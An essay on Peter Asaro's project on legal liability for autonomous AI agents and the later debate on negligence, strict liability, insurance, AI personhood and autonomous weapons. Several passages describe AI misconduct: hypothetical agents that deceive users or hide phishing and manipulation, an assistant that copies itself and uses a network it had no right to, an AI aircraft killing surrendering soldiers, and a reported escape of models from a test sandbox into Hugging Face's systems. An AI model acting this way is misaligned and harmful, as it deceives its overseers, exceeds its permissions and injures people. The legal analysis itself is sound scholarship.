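# Who answers for harm by autonomous machines: Peter Asaro's 2015 project on AI and robot policy and the liability debate since

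## The 2015 project and the liability problem it set out to solve

Liability for autonomous machines, a subject on the border between law and philosophy, concerns who must answer when a program or robot injures someone or breaks the law and no human directed or approved the particular act. A machine that acts without such direction or approval is an autonomous artificial agent. Examples include self-driving cars and software that shops online with its owner's money. Courts have long decided which human pays when a machine hurts someone, but they depend on finding a person whose conduct or product was responsible for the harm. The philosopher Peter Asaro, who teaches at The New School in New York, argued in the mid-2010s that courts may find no such person when the machine is an autonomous agent. He called this difficulty the liability problem.

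Most of the argument takes place in tort law, the part of civil law that requires someone who wrongfully harms another to compensate them. One branch, negligence, makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks. A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have anticipated that kind of harm. Another branch, product liability, makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. Criminal law aims to punish, and it usually requires a guilty state of mind (mens rea), such as intent or knowledge. Tort law and criminal law both apply only to legal persons, entities that can hold rights and duties and appear as defendants. These include human beings and companies but not robots.

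### The grant and what came of it

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, opened what it describes as the first peer-reviewed grant program for AI safety. According to FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the first round gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers. Many of the projects were technical, such as toy models of agents that let their programmers correct them. Asaro's project was in legal philosophy, and its grant was fairly small. FLI's *Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents* lists a recommended amount of $116,974, compared with an average of about $176,000 for the round.

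Asaro planned first to analyze concepts, above all autonomy, agency, intention and responsibility, and ask how far they apply to machines. He would then survey how existing law handled liability, and finally explore what future regulation might look like. According to the grant page, the project would also produce a "book-length publication" with the theoretical results and recommendations for policymakers.

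FLI's profile of Asaro, Kumar's *AI Researcher Peter Asaro* (2016), lists one publication from the project's first year or so, *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016). Asaro wrote the five-page paper for a symposium that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held at Stanford in March 2016, and a footnote on its first page acknowledges the FLI grant. The profile also lists six workshops and conferences and three presentations. Some were directly on the subject, such as a talk in Arizona on the scope and limits of liability, while others, including two blockchain workshops in Hong Kong and Sydney, were less closely related. The paper mainly covers the first of the three parts, with a short look at policy options. Asaro's slides *Regulation and the Liability Problem for Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, which FLI put online in January 2017, still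 list the regulatory mechanisms under "Future Work".

His faculty page, The New School's *Peter Asaro*, describes the FLI project as a three-year one that he "recently completed". The page lists his courses for fall 2026, but its newest publications date from 2019, so "recently" may mean several years ago. Those publications include papers on the automation of police force, predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Their subjects are close to the project's, but nothing in the list links them to the grant.

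The same page describes Asaro as "currently writing" a book on advanced robotics and social and ethical issues. NYCDH, a directory of digital humanities scholars in New York, describes his book in progress as a study of military robotics and interface design. Neither description mentions the FLI grant. The grant page promised a book of the project's own results, but searches turn up no published version. Wallach and Asaro's *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* has been published, but it is a collection they edited. For now, the short 2016 paper is the fullest statement of the project's argument.

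### The diagnosis in the 2016 paper

Asaro begins with older machines. Guns, cars and steam engines are dangerous, but a person controls them. That person acts as a "kill switch" because they can stop the machine. Human control also gives government a "policy lever", because lawmakers can change what a technology does by changing what its users and makers are liable for. Stopping the machine and using this lever both become harder as machines carry out longer and more complex tasks that people cannot follow or interrupt. The liability problem is how to keep holding people legally liable in these conditions. Asaro distinguishes it from a related "responsibility problem", which is how to make sure that people take moral responsibility for the machines they build and use.

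The argument depends on a distinction between causal, legal and moral agency. Causal agency is the capacity to bring about effects, legal agency is being answerable in law, and moral agency is being answerable morally. Adults ordinarily have all three, while a hurricane has only the first. In an earlier paper, *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro treated existing robots as having only causal agency too, though their designers and users bear responsibilities of their own. He also described cases in between. Children cannot sign contracts and are only partly answerable for what they do, and companies are answerable in law although they are not individual moral agents. He thought robots might one day move along this continuum, but he warned against treating them as moral agents too early, because people could then avoid responsibility for what they do through robots.

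Asaro's 2016 diagnosis begins with prediction. A manufacturer must foresee the likely problems with its product, and Asaro lists three tests that courts use: whether the manufacturer knew of the problem, whether a reasonable person should have foreseen it, and whether standard industry practice would have revealed it. Each test depends on the problem being discoverable, which can be in doubt for systems that learn. Engineers can still analyze and test a system that is trained and then frozen, much as they would test a bridge. But if a system keeps learning after release, its behavior comes to depend on data that neither its designer nor its user has seen. Asaro thinks many such systems will be unpredictable in practice and some may be unpredictable in principle.

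He thinks the law could still deal with this, either by making whoever introduces the unpredictability pay for it or by finding some way to manage the risk.

The second step concerns the people around the machine. The manufacturer of an ordinary product is not liable for harm caused by how other people use or maintain it. If a man uses a hammer as a weapon, he is liable and the toolmaker is not. A car manufacturer need only tell owners about brake service, while the owner has to get worn pads changed and the mechanic has to change them properly. An autonomous agent may do damage when no person has misused it, and the agent itself cannot be held liable because it has causal agency but not legal agency. In a learning system, part of the cause also lies in the training data, and a dataset cannot be a defendant. Asaro adds that if someone deliberately tampered with the data, that person could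 be pursued.

This second factor would cause little trouble on its own either, although Asaro leaves this half of the argument implicit. A thermostat also acts without being a legal agent, but it causes little concern because its maker can predict what it will do and answers for it when it fails. When both factors are present, the maker says that no reasonable person could have foreseen the act, there is no user whose misuse explains it, and the machine itself cannot be sued or made to pay, so the victim bears the loss.

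Parents may be liable for what their small children do, but usually not for what their adult children do, because adults have learned enough to become legal agents. Similarly, an employer pays when a delivery driver hits a parked car while making deliveries, but if the driver has taken the truck to visit a friend, which lawyers call a frolic, the driver pays instead. In both cases, the law releases one party when another becomes answerable. A machine that has learned to act in ways its maker could not foresee resembles the grown child or the driver on a frolic, except that there is nobody else to hold liable.

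The analogies can also support the opposite conclusion. Parents escape liability because their child has become a legal agent, which a robot never becomes. On that reading, the maker remains liable, like the parent of a young child, and there is no gap. Asaro leaned this way in an earlier paper, where he wrote that even if a robot could learn ethical rules, the designer of the learning method would still be responsible for how well it worked. The case for a gap therefore depends on the further claim that courts will excuse a maker who could not foresee the particular act. Rachum-Twaig (2020) accepts something close to this claim, and argues that negligence and product liability are inadequate for AI-based robots because the robots lack personhood and agency and people cannot predict or explain what they do.

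Asaro doubts that treating present machines as legal persons would help, since he does not consider them legal agents in any real sense. He adds that even if later machines did qualify, it would be unclear whether the legal subject was one running copy of a program or all the copies together, and how anyone could punish it.

### The shopping bot

Asaro mentions in passing a case that was in the news just before the grant. In 2014 the artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo wrote a program called the Random Darknet Shopper for an exhibition in Switzerland. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *When Thinking Machines Break the Law* that the bot had $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on a random item from an anonymous online black market. It bought fake Diesel jeans, Nike trainers, a baseball cap with a hidden camera, ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport. Vice reported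 that the sellers mailed their goods straight to the gallery, which put them in a display case. The public prosecutor in St. Gallen seized the work on January 12, 2015, the day after the show closed.

Nobody could have said what would arrive in a given week, but the artists had chosen to have the bot buy at random on a market that sold drugs, and over enough weeks it was very likely to buy some contraband. The law professor Ryan Calo had discussed almost this scenario on a panel the year before. In *A Robot Really Committed A Crime*, he observed that a person who programs such a bot intends to surprise herself, not to buy contraband, so the requirement of mens rea might leave "crimes without perpetrators". He was less sure that this applied to the artists. In Splinter's *Robots are starting to break the law*, he explained that in the United States much would depend on the wording of the statute.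 The artists have an argument if it prohibits knowingly buying drugs, but they may well be guilty if recklessness is enough, since they released the bot where an unlawful result was close to certain. He added that leaving it running until it produced contraband was hard to distinguish from intent.

The second factor is much weaker here. The bot made the purchases and was not a legal agent, but the people behind it were easy to find. Smoljo told the *Guardian* that he and Weisskopf owned the drugs and were responsible for everything the bot did, because they had executed the code.

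The prosecutor brought no charges. The authorities destroyed the ecstasy and returned everything else. According to the artists, quoted in Vice, the prosecutor wrote in the order that possessing the drug was a reasonable means of starting a public debate. A police spokesman gave a different reason, repeated in The Washington Times (2015), that the artists never meant to sell or consume the tablets. Under both explanations, the artists were the people to judge, and the fact that a machine bought the drug was not what excused them.

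The case is therefore a mild instance of Asaro's problem. The bot did not learn, its operators came forward, and no injured person was asking for compensation. A harder case would be a household shopping agent that keeps learning from its orders after the sale. After months of good service, it buys a dangerous chemical that poisons a guest, who is left with a hospital bill. The owner never asked for the chemical, and the maker says that no test before release would have revealed this behavior. Both factors operate at once in this case.

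### How much existing law can absorb

Asaro's paper calls traditional approaches to liability inadequate for autonomous agents, but he has sometimes sounded less concerned. *Legal Issues with Robots*, from Stanford CIS, the law school center where he was a scholar, quotes his remark to a reporter about product liability: "For the most part, it applies to these systems as it always has." He expected difficult cases and new precedents. The remark is undated, so it doesn't show that he changed his mind. The two statements are compatible if the paper is mainly about systems that keep learning after release and the remark is about robots already on the market, a reading that makes the problem considerably narrower.

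A more serious difficulty is the meaning of "foreseeable". Asaro writes as if a maker who cannot predict what a system will do cannot foresee the harm either. Negligence law usually requires only that the defendant should have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact path to it. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, gives the example of an agent that controls a home's appliances, switches on the electric stove while the resident sleeps and sets fire to something nearby. The injured resident will describe the risk broadly, as burns from software that can operate a stove, while the developer will describe it narrowly, as one strange chain of computation that nobody could have imagined. The harm was plainly foreseeable under the broad description. Abungu finds the same view in work by Gabriel Weil, who would hold developers liable if they could reasonably anticipate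 the general risk, and Maarten Herbosch, who thinks negligence law needs refinement rather than an overhaul.

Abungu also attributes the unpredictability to developers' "abstraction choices", whereas Asaro presents it as a property of learning systems. In Abungu's account, developers prefer accuracy and efficiency to systems that people can interpret, and they deliberately give up direct control. He argues that it would be unfair to let them use ignorance they engineered as a defense. This develops Asaro's own concession that the law could charge those who introduce the unpredictability.

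Still, the objection does not rule out the first factor. Judges choose how broadly to describe a harm, and Abungu cites other researchers who think it unclear how courts will do so in AI cases. He also proposes a reform, which suggests he does not think current doctrine reliably protects victims. His main proposal concerns duty, the threshold question of whether the defendant owed the victim any care. In states where judges decide this by looking closely at what was foreseeable, he wants them to accept as a general category that autonomous agents can injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. He would leave the detailed inquiry to the later stages, where the court asks whether the defendant was careless and whether the carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury. His article covers only personal injury. For economic and emotional harm, Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort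 Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should widen the duty of care so that victims have redress when general-purpose models behave in ways that closely resemble serious human wrongdoing.

Some recent writers are closer to Asaro. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, notes that AI companies often say they cannot know how a system reached a harmful decision, while foreseeability is central to tort law. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that AI makes unusual and even unforeseeable errors, and that this "foreseeability gap" produces many of the hard questions in the field. The broad description works well for a stove and a fire, but less well when a system causes a kind of harm that nobody associated with its task. How often that will happen is an empirical question that none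 of these arguments settles.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) respond most directly to the second factor, agency without legal status, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They accept that AI programs lack human-like intentions but argue that this matters little, because the law has long had two ways to deal with absent or unknowable intentions. The first is to ascribe an intention. If a person acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain to follow, the law treats them as having intended it. The second is to apply an objective standard, which measures conduct against what a reasonable person would do, whatever the actor had in mind. Ayres and Balkin would apply both methods to AI and place the resulting liability on the people and companies that design, supply or use the program. They argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent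 with an artificial one.

Ayres and Balkin think this is fair because when the law requires a real state of mind, it mostly does so to protect human freedom. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, since a stricter rule would frighten people out of speaking. A program has no freedom to protect and cannot be frightened. So when a language model invents a criminal record for a real person, Ayres and Balkin would treat the model like a badly designed product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training material, testing, and filtering the output, rather than what the model knew. Applied to the shopping bot, their approach would replace the puzzle about mens rea with the simpler question of whether reasonable people would let a program buy at random on a black market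 without a filter.

Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar result with a different argument in *The Phantom Agent*. They argue that attributing an AI system's conduct to people serves the practical purpose that proposals for AI personhood were meant to serve. If they are right, Asaro's second factor is much less threatening than he supposed, because the law can hold a person liable without first finding someone who intended or directed the act.

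Two parts of the liability problem remain, however. Ayres and Balkin would have the law presume that programs intend the "reasonable and foreseeable consequences" of what they do, and designers take reasonable care by guarding against risks they could anticipate. The solution therefore still depends on foreseeability, so the disagreement over how broadly to describe a harm remains. The second part is practical, because attributing responsibility requires someone to attribute it to. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, thinks that words like "autonomous" and "unpredictable" mislead lawyers about AI, and that the main challenge is how many different people's conduct contributes to one injury. AI agents can make attribution even harder. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on agents that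 now transact and publish without a human approving each act. She writes that the law has given personhood to nonhuman things for two thousand years, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, and that each time it worked through human officeholders whom a court could locate, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder, and sometimes no identifiable responsible human at all.

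## Choosing a rule for who pays

When existing law leaves a victim with nobody to sue, courts or lawmakers have to decide who should pay. Asaro judges the possible rules by two tests. First, people liable for an autonomous agent should understand the size of the risk they are accepting and have enough control over the system to manage it. Second, victims should receive adequate compensation, so somebody must have the money or insurance to pay them. He wants a rule that meets both tests and still encourages useful inventions. In his 2016 paper, he reviews tort law's existing rules and some more drastic options, and objects to all of them.

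To compare the rules, suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 delivery robots in use, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of causing an accident that does $1 million of harm. The fleet would cause about ten accidents a year, so the expected harm is $10 million a year, or $1,000 per robot.

### Joint and several liability

More than one party may share the blame for an accident. Suppose one of the robots causes $1 million in harm, and a court finds the small company that deployed it 90% at fault and the manufacturer 10% at fault. The manufacturer is rich, but the deployer has only $100,000. If each pays only its own share, the manufacturer pays $100,000 and the deployer, which owes $900,000, pays the $100,000 it has, so the victim gets $200,000. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole sum from either of them, so the victim gets the full $1 million, most of it from the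 manufacturer.

Asaro agrees that this rule compensates victims well when a large company or a government is among the defendants. But he worries that a manufacturer that may have to pay for other people's mistakes will try to stop customers from modifying its products, which would hurt hobbyists and open-source developers, who build on other people's work. Victims may also go uncompensated when a product made by one of these developers injures them, because the developers seldom have the money to pay.

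The objection is weaker than it looks. A manufacturer that locks down its robots is taking the kind of control that Asaro's test requires for liability. If each party pays only its share, careless modification still has a cost, and in the example $800,000 of it falls on the victim.

AI developers already limit by contract what they owe their customers. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other large developers offer comparable terms. A deployer that compensates a victim may therefore recover very little from the developer. The cap does not bind a bystander who never signed the contract, so joint and several liability would still let the bystander recover damages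 from the developer.

### Strict liability

Strict liability goes further by making a named party, usually the maker or the owner, pay for any damage however careful they were. Someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable because people expect tigers to hurt someone if they escape, while the owner of a domestic animal ordinarily is not. Some roboticists have suggested sorting robots in the same way. Asaro asks how anyone would establish that a robot is domesticated, and that it stays so, when it can change itself after the sale. He also expects strict liability to slow the adoption of useful systems, since firms would face a large and uncertain risk and some would go out of business. It might work for self-driving cars, medical-care robots and financial trading algorithms, where profits are high enough to attract companies with a lot of capital.

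Volvo's pledge fits that prediction. *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016), an FLI article about Asaro's work, reported that Volvo and other large companies intended to accept strict liability for their self-driving cars. It argued that this gives manufacturers a reason to make the cars as safe as possible. The pledge shows that at least one large manufacturer thought it could operate under strict liability, but it is little evidence about start-ups, which could not absorb the same losses.

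The safety argument for strict liability is that it gives manufacturers a financial reason to install safeguards. Suppose a safeguard for the delivery robots costs $400 per robot each year and prevents $500 of expected harm by halving the risk of an accident. A manufacturer that has to pay for every accident saves $100 per robot by installing it. Negligence law may also lead the manufacturer to install it, because a court could well find it careless to leave the safeguard out. But the victim would have to learn that the safeguard existed and prove that it would have prevented the injury. Once the safeguard is installed, negligence law leaves the victims of the remaining five accidents a year to bear their own losses, whereas strict liability makes the manufacturer pay for them.

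Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is a persistent advocate of strict liability for advanced AI. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After a car crash, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the driver needed such a heavy car. He expects them to ask AI companies only whether they used well-established safety techniques, which may not be good enough.

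He also helped design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, that addresses Asaro's gap almost directly. His example is a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals identities, and hides this from the user. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victim showed that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The victim would not need to identify a precaution the developer had missed, which may be impossible under current law.

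Weil also answers the worry about innovation, arguing in *Your AI Breaks It?* that liability discourages a developer only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, and that society should then want the developer to hesitate. This is persuasive if the developer receives most of the benefits, but Ramakrishnan stresses that other people often receive them. Suppose that each delivery robot does $1,200 of good a year but earns its manufacturer only $800 after other costs. With the safeguard installed, strict liability costs the manufacturer $900 per robot, $400 for the safeguard and $500 for the remaining accidents. Because this exceeds the $800 it earns, the manufacturer would withdraw the robots even though they do more good than harm.

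Ramakrishnan therefore defends a negligence rule, which he considers more sensitive to benefits that go to others. To help victims prove carelessness, he would borrow a malfunction doctrine from product liability. A victim could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model behaved much as a criminal would, or clearly fell short of the safety that people may legitimately expect.

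The weight his objection deserves probably depends on the product. A delivery robot mostly benefits people who pay for deliveries, while a general-purpose model may help many people who pay its developer nothing. Some recent scholars therefore reject a single rule for all AI. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would choose among negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation depending on the application and the type of harm.

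Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, treats physical and financial harm differently. For physical injuries he proposes a federal no-fault scheme modeled on workers' compensation. An agency would award fixed benefits funded by manufacturers and deployers, and victims would give up their claims under state tort law. He gives three reasons. The companies can prevent accidents at the lowest cost. Consumers have little incentive to avoid dangerous products, partly because their health insurers charge them no more for using one. The accidents that remain happen separately, so insurers can cover them. Investment losses are harder to insure because a falling market hurts everyone at once, and he would leave financial advice by AI to existing law.

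### Whether insurers will cover the risk

Insurance could help small firms bear strict liability, because many companies would pay premiums into a pool that compensates victims. Asaro questions whether actuaries could estimate the risk well enough to set a premium. He thinks this would take expertise and probably some way to make the systems more predictable. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium for the delivery robots is $1,000 each. If the true risk could be ten times lower or higher, the fair premium could be anything from $100 to $10,000. An insurer would lose money if it set the premium too low, and it would find no customers if the premium were too high.

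Without insurance, strict liability can leave victims uncompensated and weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. A manufacturer with $2 million can pay for only two of the ten accidents expected each year. It also has less reason to install the safeguard, which costs $400 per robot, because the most it can lose is $2 million, or $200 per robot. Strict liability therefore works best together with a duty to insure. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also recommends mandatory insurance, because an insurer that is too lenient about safety loses its own money. Several proposals would have private organizations certify AI systems as safe, but developers would choose and pay these certifiers, which would give them a motive to be lenient.

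In late 2026 insurers still cover many AI risks, but they increasingly reserve the right to exclude them. Most existing business policies do not mention AI, and CSIS reports that people in the industry generally take them to cover it. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American liability insurers build on, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. An insurer that adds it to a general liability policy no longer pays for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" such a system. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. Insurers with approval may still choose not to use the exclusion, and AIG has stated that it has no current plans to do so.

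The result is confusing for anyone trying to buy cover. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers have not checked theirs. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found a divided market with no clear standard. The January exclusion may not apply to the delivery robots. It defines generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create "content or responses", and lawyers could argue over whether a robot that swerves into a pedestrian has produced a response. The Insurance Services Office is now drafting exclusions for AI agents, and these would be more likely to apply to the robots.

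A few specialist insurers sell AI cover. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Either limit would pay for an average year of robot accidents. But all 10,000 robots may run the same software, and a faulty update that caused 1,000 accidents in a week would do $1 billion of harm. Insurance pools depend on few customers having accidents at the same time, and CSIS considers correlated failure an important reason AI cover remains so limited. Correlated failure also weakens Logue's argument, which assumes that robot accidents are independent.

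Insurers have so far added exclusions more because they fear future losses than because they have made large payouts. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reported for Reuters that the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh described claims to date as "very limited" and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion. But lawsuits over generative AI are increasing quickly, and CSIS thinks the most basic problem is that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or how well they control them. An insurer that cannot tell whether the robot manufacturer has a safeguard in place cannot give it a discount for one.

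Asaro's doubt about actuaries has held up well. Experience with cyber insurance suggests that even a healthy insurance market might do little for safety. According to CSIS's summary of their research, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and seldom enforced serious security requirements.

### Harm too large for anyone to pay

Asaro mentions in one sentence that some risks may be catastrophic and beyond the reach of these rules. They are Weil's main subject. An AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether a possible disaster would be large or enormous. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting some of the money earlier through punitive damages, which a court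 awards on top of compensation. When a system does modest harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for both the harm and the larger risk it took.

His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and struggles to find volunteers. It manipulates people into taking part instead of reporting the difficulty, and some suffer terrible side effects. The victims can sue for their injuries, but the system has also shown that it will deceive people in ways its makers never intended. A more capable system with the same tendency might hide it until it could do far more damage.

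The proposal depends on how many such near misses occur for every catastrophe, and nobody knows that ratio. If there are *n*, and a catastrophe would do harm *H*, each near miss has to carry punitive damages of *H*/*n* for the developer to face the whole expected cost. A court cannot collect more than some maximum sum *M*, roughly what a developer can insure, so the method works only for catastrophes that do harm up to *n* × *M*. That limit is 1,000 × *M* if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only 10 × *M* if there are ten, which Weil concedes is unlikely to be enough for the most extreme risks.

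A break-in in the summer of 2026 suggests how hard the calculation would be. OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS, the models touched no customer data, and none of that summer's similar incidents did substantial harm. A court applying Weil's proposal would first need some injury to compensate. It would then have to estimate how bad the incident might have been, and experts disagree about that by orders of magnitude. Weil wants researchers to develop methods for such estimates.

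He has since combined the idea with his other proposals in a framework of strict liability, punitive damages, and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's announcement of a talk by him (2026). Critics doubt that liability can achieve so much. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

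Ramakrishnan's 2026 article adds the more troubling objection that the threat of liability discourages AI developers from investigating the risks of their own systems and publishing what they find, since the findings may become evidence for future plaintiffs. Society relies on developers to discover these risks. Punitive damages for near misses would seem to discourage them further, since a company that reported one could face an award many times larger than the harm. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong.

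Weil also accepts that liability has limits. It works badly when harm results from a long chain of causes, and it gives companies too little reason to pay for safety research that benefits their competitors. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring official approval for AI systems, as the United States does for drugs. The two men therefore disagree more about which tool governments should rely on first than about whether liability is sufficient.

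### Making the machine a legal person

Another option is to let victims sue the machine. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) sees little doubt that a state could give AI systems some kind of legal personality and notes that law-reform bodies have suggested a legal entity for the software that drives a car. In 2017 the European Parliament raised a similar idea for robots.

Asaro's objections about copies and punishment apply to the delivery robots. The defendant might be one robot or the program that runs on all 10,000, and a robot owns nothing that could pay a hospital bill. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that companies can merge two systems, which leaves unclear whose obligations survive, and argues that personhood for present systems would cause more problems than it solves. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports that critics also fear developers would use an AI "person"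 to avoid paying for the harm their products do.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib give the most developed reply in *How to Count AIs* (2026). They imagine a homeowner who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can say which program decided to use that network. The authors think the law needs to trace each action to a responsible human, and to tell AI agents apart so that it can penalize the right one.

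They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Its acts would count in law only if they carried a secure digital certificate. This solves the problem of copies, because the company is the legal person however many programs work for it. Punishment would mean taking its money. The authors expect those in charge of an A-corp to avoid illegal acts that would deprive it of money and computing power, because programs need both to achieve almost any goal.

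The A-corp proposal answers Asaro's objections better than simple personhood does, but it does not guarantee victims any compensation. The human owners would be responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. In other cases the victim would depend on what the A-corp owned, and an A-corp with little property would be no better as a defendant than the robot manufacturer with $2 million. Lawmakers could require every A-corp to hold enough money or insurance, but then insurers would again have to estimate the risk. It is also still only a theory that AI systems will respond sensibly to fines.

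### Prohibiting or permitting everything

Asaro also considers two simpler policies. The first, which he calls the precautionary approach, is for governments to prohibit autonomous agents. To the extent that it worked, a ban would prevent the benefits as well as the harm. The loss of benefits is a good argument against banning delivery robots, but it doesn't rule out narrower bans, and Asaro supports one on machines that decide to use lethal force.

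The permissive approach is to allow autonomous agents and let society absorb the damage. Asaro predicts that many victims would get nothing and that the public would turn against the technology. A defender could say that it is too early for new rules. Kevin Frazier argued that norms around AI are still forming, that judges and state governments lack the expertise to enforce liability consistently, and that differing state rules would burden small developers. Weil replied in a 2025 essay that customers can abandon a dangerous product but bystanders cannot. In the example, people who never ordered a delivery would bear most of the $10 million in annual harm under a purely permissive policy.

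Asaro's slides list a gentler version in which the state or society pays. A public fund would compensate the victims, but unless the fund charged the manufacturer according to the risk, the manufacturer would have no financial reason to buy the $400 safeguard.

### Asaro's call to rethink agency

Asaro prefers none of these rules. He objects that strict liability and similar approaches are attempts to manage autonomous agents while preserving traditional concepts, and he would rather "find a simpler and more powerful solution" by rethinking agency, causation and responsibility. He admits that how this would work is not yet clear. As next steps, he proposes separating the purposes of machines from those of the people who use them, and distinguishing types of agency on that basis.

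An article Asaro published in 2014 gives a little more detail. *The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility* (Chinen, 2016) quotes its call for theories of punishment, agency and responsibility that apply to "systems of humans and machines working together". Chinen takes this to mean that the law will have to deal with large organizations and long supply chains, although it more readily holds individuals responsible for their own faults. This approach is plausible, but neither the 2014 passage nor Chinen's paper explains how a court would divide responsibility within such a system.

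The omission weakens the argument considerably. Asaro rejects strict liability partly because of its practical effects, such as slower innovation, but his own solution has no practical effects to compare with these. A court couldn't use it to decide who should pay for an accident with a delivery robot, and it gives the manufacturer no reason to install the safeguard. His complaint that strict liability leaves the nature of autonomous agency unresolved is also less serious than he suggests, because courts hold a tiger's keeper liable for its attacks without deciding what kind of agent a tiger is. A better theory of agency would matter more for punishment, where intentions are legally relevant.

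Asaro also does not explain what to do when his two tests conflict. Strict liability backed by compulsory insurance could compensate every victim of a robot that keeps learning, even though its manufacturer cannot fully understand or control what it will do. He treats that understanding and control as necessary for justice, but he never says whether a victim should go without compensation when nobody has that understanding and control.

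## Decisions Asaro would not hand to machines

Asaro leaves open who should pay for an accident with a delivery robot, but he wants governments to ban machines that decide for themselves to use violent or lethal force. The makers of a self-driving car try to avoid injuries, while anyone who uses a weapon intends harm. Asaro told Davey that this intention "carries a special legal and moral burden" to ensure that people use weapons only in legitimate circumstances.

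War also removes most of the remedies that tort law gives to victims. If a defective weapon kills the wrong person, the army that bought it can sue the supplier, but Asaro thinks the victim's side has no real legal recourse. That leaves criminal law, and he notes that war crimes require intent. When an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier, nobody may have intended the death.

### The accountability gap

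An accountability gap exists when a machine does serious harm and a court could not properly hold any human responsible. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who two years later founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Asaro and two others, imagined such a case. An aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge.

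Asaro's project slides list who might be responsible in such cases: the programmers, the commanders, the operators, the weapon, the state or, in practice, nobody. The slides do not discuss these one by one, but Asaro's *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) gives much of the reasoning.

Programmers would be guilty if they had told the aircraft to kill prisoners. More probably, they meant to build a lawful weapon and did not foresee what it would do. The weapon may have no operator, or it may be so unpredictable that blaming the operator would be unfair. Commanders are better candidates for blame, because military law requires them to supervise their subordinates. Asaro fears that autonomous weapons would undermine this duty and protect commanders from responsibility for what would otherwise count as a war crime. He also expects commanders to feel less responsible as weapons become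 harder to predict.

An autonomous weapon has only causal agency, so there is no point in putting it on trial. Asaro wants other countries to hold states accountable for the weapons they design and use, but this is a partial solution, because a state cannot go to prison and holding it responsible does not identify the person who did wrong.

Asaro's remedy is that a weapon system "has to allow humans to actually exercise their moral agency". According to Davey, this means commanders must show they can fully control a system before they take it to war. Diplomats and campaigners call a similar requirement meaningful human control: a person must understand the system's use of force and be able to decide on it. In his 2012 paper, Asaro argues that having a person push the button is not enough. That person needs training, relevant information and time to think, and must be accountable for the decision.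 Someone who approves a rapid stream of targets on a screen may be "no better than an automaton". Asaro considers it unethical to design a system that puts people in that position.

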